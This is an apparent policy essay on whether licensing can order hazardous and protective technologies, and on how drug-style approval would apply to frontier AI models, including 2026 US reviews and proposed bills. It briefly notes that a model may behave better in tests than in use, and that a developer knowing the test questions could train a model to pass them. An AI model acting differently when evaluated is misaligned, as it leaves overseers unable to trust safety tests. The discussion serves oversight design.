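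Licensing can put a protective technology ahead of a hazardous one only if the hazardous product is delayed long enough relative to the protection, or if a law makes it wait for the protection. Officials must also be able to recognise the hazardous product and stop it before it does serious harm. They need a clear test of whether the protection is ready, and the rule has to cover the government's own projects if those carry the same danger.

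Brain implants come closest to meeting these conditions. A surgeon has to put each one in, so a company can't easily sell them in secret, and the FDA already decides which ones may go on sale. One danger is that someone could take control of an implant remotely. Since 2023, makers of network-connected medical devices have had to show the FDA how they will protect the devices from hackers, so the agency can insist on that protection before people use an implant, without any new power to link separate products. It could do much the same for a gene therapy if the treatment included its own protection, such as a way to switch it off. Other medicines also fit if an antidote would make them safer, but the dabigatran case shows how harmful waiting for the antidote can be.

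Fission reactors are large, slow to build and impossible to hide, so officials have plenty of time to require a safer fuel or cooling system. Licensing is less able to set the order when the protection is outside the plant, as with a national waste site. Fusion machines are almost as easy to regulate, but there is less reason to make them wait because they can't melt down and produce no spent fuel.

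Engineered organisms only partly meet the conditions. Officials could bar companies from releasing a self-spreading organism until someone had tested a way to remove it. Sandberg mentions an American military research programme that has worked on reversing gene edits and cleaning up after accidental releases. The rule would work for companies and universities that apply for permission, but a single secret release could spread as far as an approved one. Nanoscale materials made in ordinary factories would be easier to control, provided the EPA reviewed new forms of old chemicals before they went on sale.

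How well licensing could control molecular manufacturing depends largely on how the first machines are made. If they needed rare equipment from one supplier, a government could control them for some time. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and Nielsen thinks a competitor might need more than a decade to match it. The United States has used that monopoly to restrict China's access to the machines. If the first molecular machines could instead copy themselves from common materials, one unlicensed machine would be enough to defeat the licensing system.

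Brain emulation might begin with expensive scanners and very large computers, which a government could license. But an emulation, once made, would be a computer file. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and largely failed, because people could easily send the code across borders. Licensing would have to control the scanning, since officials would have little chance of recovering every copy afterwards.

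## Should the AI systems themselves need a licence?

If a few AI systems produce most new inventions, a government could license those systems as well as, or instead of, each product. A company would need permission to release a very capable AI system, or even to train one, whatever people later invented with it. In October 2026 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

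### One licence for many inventions

A licence for AI systems could cover inventions that no agency licenses today, such as molecular manufacturing. But it would not necessarily change the order in which inventions arrive. If the same system would invent both a hazardous product and the protection against it, holding the system back delays both equally. The delay could even do harm if someone uses an unlicensed system to invent the hazardous product in the meantime.

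To change the order, officials would have to attach conditions to the licence. They could permit a system's use in vaccine research but forbid its use in altering viruses. But a system that predicts which mutations help a virus evade a vaccine could help someone design a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. The developer would have to judge users' purposes from what they typed, and some users would disguise theirs.

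Controlling who gets a system first is easier. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or a criminal exploit them. Suppose companies need 45 days to find and repair their flaws, and criminals can start using the system on the day of its public release. If the companies get it 30 days early, they are exposed for 15 days instead of 45. But if a rival developer publicly releases an equally capable system ten days into that head start, the companies are exposed for 35 days.

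### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA's reputation, has examined whether the agency's methods would suit the most capable AI models. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain that drug approval relies on a product that officials can identify, a known company behind it and tests that measure its risks. Drugs must also be hard to develop or sell in secret. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, but stress that it might in future.

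The product is hard to define because it keeps changing. A pill contains the same molecule after approval as before, but a customer can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either change could make the model more dangerous, so officials would have to decide when an altered model needs a new licence. They would also find it harder to combine evidence, since reports from thousands of differently altered models are less comparable than reports from thousands of patients taking the same pill. The company that deploys a model may not have built it, and so may lack the expertise and access to test it properly.

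Carpenter and Ezell's second problem is deep uncertainty about harm. Drug reviewers know to look for harms such as liver damage, which scientists have measured for decades. With AI, people may be able to list some possible harms but not estimate their probabilities, and there may be other harms that nobody has imagined. Developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, but testers mostly find the kinds of flaw they think to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

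A company could easily put a million questions to a model, and if none produced a dangerous answer, the rule of dividing three by the number of safe uses would put the risk below about 3 in a million. But this estimate holds only if the test questions resemble the ones users will ask. Patients in a drug trial are a rough guide to later patients, whereas a criminal user of a model will keep trying questions until he finds one that the testers missed.

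The third problem is that the risks can spread. An abandoned drug usually harms no one, but a thief could copy an unreleased AI model and use it anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring permission earlier, for large training runs or data centres. Developers could also move to a country with looser rules. Because the harm could cross borders, Carpenter and Ezell think countries would need common rules much more than they do for medicines.

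Enforcement would be difficult too. Five years after the FDA approved its new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell find no comparable oversight of AI.

### What could still work

Training a leading AI model takes so much computing power that data centre owners, and perhaps officials, could notice it. It also costs so much that few developers can do it. Carpenter and Ezell think both facts make licensing more promising, but cheaper training methods would make training harder to notice and open it to more developers.

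One proposal is to learn from lighter rules, such as registering models and reporting incidents, before requiring licences. Drug regulation also grew in stages, and the stricter laws depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Several states have begun with lighter rules. Tam's *United States* reports that California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

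Learning gradually is risky because the lesson may come from a disaster. *Certified Safe* recounts how more than 100 Americans died in 1937 after taking a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The deaths led Congress to pass the 1938 drug law. Carpenter and Ezell accept that a catastrophe caused by AI might be hard to recover from, which could justify strict rules from the start.

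*Certified Safe* sets out such rules, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. A company would need permission before using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. It would have to predict the model's abilities and show that it could protect the model from theft. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the company would plan experiments to test the model against each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the company could deploy it.

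Starting the licensing process before training deals with some of the risk of theft, and planning the tests during training could shorten the wait afterwards. But *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for testing them. A licensing threshold based on computing power might cover harmless models too. If the aim is to control inventions, another problem is that a company might quietly use a model internally before getting permission, and its staff could start inventing things at once.

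As evidence that certification works, *Certified Safe* reports that only two people died in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people killed abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, though the FAA had certified the plane. The FAA also had decades of crashes to learn from.

The AI Now Institute found that the FDA loses power once a drug is on sale. This applies even more strongly to AI models that anyone can download, because no regulator could recall every copy.

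### American reviews of AI models in 2026

In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the FDA approves medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the technology industry and other parts of the White House objected. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, says that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets this as ruling out an FDA for AI, but notes that the order also calls for the kind of benchmark a compulsory system would need.

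The order created a voluntary programme instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the government can examine a new model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Whether the programme covers a model depends on a classified test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

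Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners. The news site Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

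The administration finished its rules for the programme by the deadline of 1 August, but would not disclose what they contained or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The rules were still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.

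The label is partly right. The government influenced when two companies could release their models, and OpenAI agreed to its request just after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. But two cases do not show that every developer needs permission. The delays were also short, at 19 days for Anthropic's models and 12 days between GPT-5.6's limited release and the reported approval.

The administration has since added more oversight without creating a formal licence. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls and outside audits. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. In October a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

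### Compared with drugs and reactors

The AI reviews lack much of what made drug and reactor licensing effective:

| Feature | Medicines | Reactors | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Public laws, rules and guidance | Public laws, rules and guidance | Unpublished framework, classified test |
| Required evidence | Usually clinical trials | Safety and environmental reports | None under the voluntary programme |
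| Appeal | Agency hearing, then court | Hearing board, commissioners, then court | No published procedure |
| Expert staff | Reviewers who reanalyse trial data | More than 2,000 staff, after heavy losses | A small testing centre and intelligence agency staff |

The government has good reason to keep some of the test secret, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But it could publish the deadlines, the grounds for restricting a model and the way to appeal without revealing the questions. Anthropic had little protection of this kind in June. Export control law exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual form of court review, although a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

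The Commerce Department's testing centre has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación from November 2026. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. At the NRC's 2024 hourly rate, $10 million would buy about 31,500 hours of work, roughly a third of what an average combined reactor licence takes. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that helps develop the classified test, has far more money, but outsiders can't judge how much of it goes to AI.

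### What American law would allow

A president probably could not create a full licensing system without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. In 2022 it held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide certain questions of great economic and political importance. Congress wrote the export control law mainly to restrict what leaves the country, so it would be a weak basis for licensing every domestic release.

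Congress could pass a licensing law, but the First Amendment might limit it. In 1999 a federal appeals court found that encryption code could be protected speech and that the government's rules for licensing its export lacked adequate safeguards. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before there was a final ruling. An AI model is harder to describe as speech, because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read. If courts still treated it as speech, a 1965 ruling on film censorship would be relevant, because it required censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film.

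A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would set a time limit on government review of AI models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to let the NSA examine powerful models for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model. The 1938 drug law had a similar default, which Congress removed in 1962.

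Anthropic has circulated a draft that would leave the decision to a federal judge. The Commerce Department would have to show an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. This would be an emergency brake, not a licence, because the government would have to prove the danger, as the FDA had to with ephedra. Anthropic is one of the companies the draft would regulate.

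None of the federal proposals had become law by late November. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act. The earlier version would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

### Objections and replies

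Critics argue that AI changes too fast to be licensed. Alan Al-Qareh, an AI analyst quoted in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" for AI* (2026), says that a drug takes ten years to reach patients while an AI model is out of date in six months. He also warns that only the largest companies could afford an approval process costing $1 billion, roughly what Hinton says drug approval costs. A review lasting years would make little sense for a product with such a short life. But the House bill allows at most 60 days for review, a third of six months, and companies could do some of the testing during training.

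The worry that licensing would hurt small companies is well founded, since large drug companies owed much of their advantage to familiarity with the FDA. Secret rules put small companies at a greater disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. Publishing the requirements would help these developers, though they would still have to pay for their tests.

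A licence also gives politicians power over a technology that many people use to find information. The Center for American Progress imagines the government secretly letting one party's campaign use a new model before an election while denying it to the other. The center still thinks a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

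Others would give the job to private bodies. In 2025 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now affiliated with OpenAI, proposed that government-authorised private organisations certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would keep officials out of decisions about individual models, but it would also benefit companies such as OpenAI. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* likewise prefers letting companies choose their own auditors, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish those that break their public promises. Gottheimer replies that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

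Al-Qareh would instead make AI companies buy insurance and pay for the harm they cause. Supporters of licensing answer that this cannot work for the worst harms. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, argues that nobody can compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe, so the government must be able to stop a model before it causes one. Shavell's work on firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause supports that reasoning. However, a licence would prevent a catastrophe only if the tests could detect the danger.
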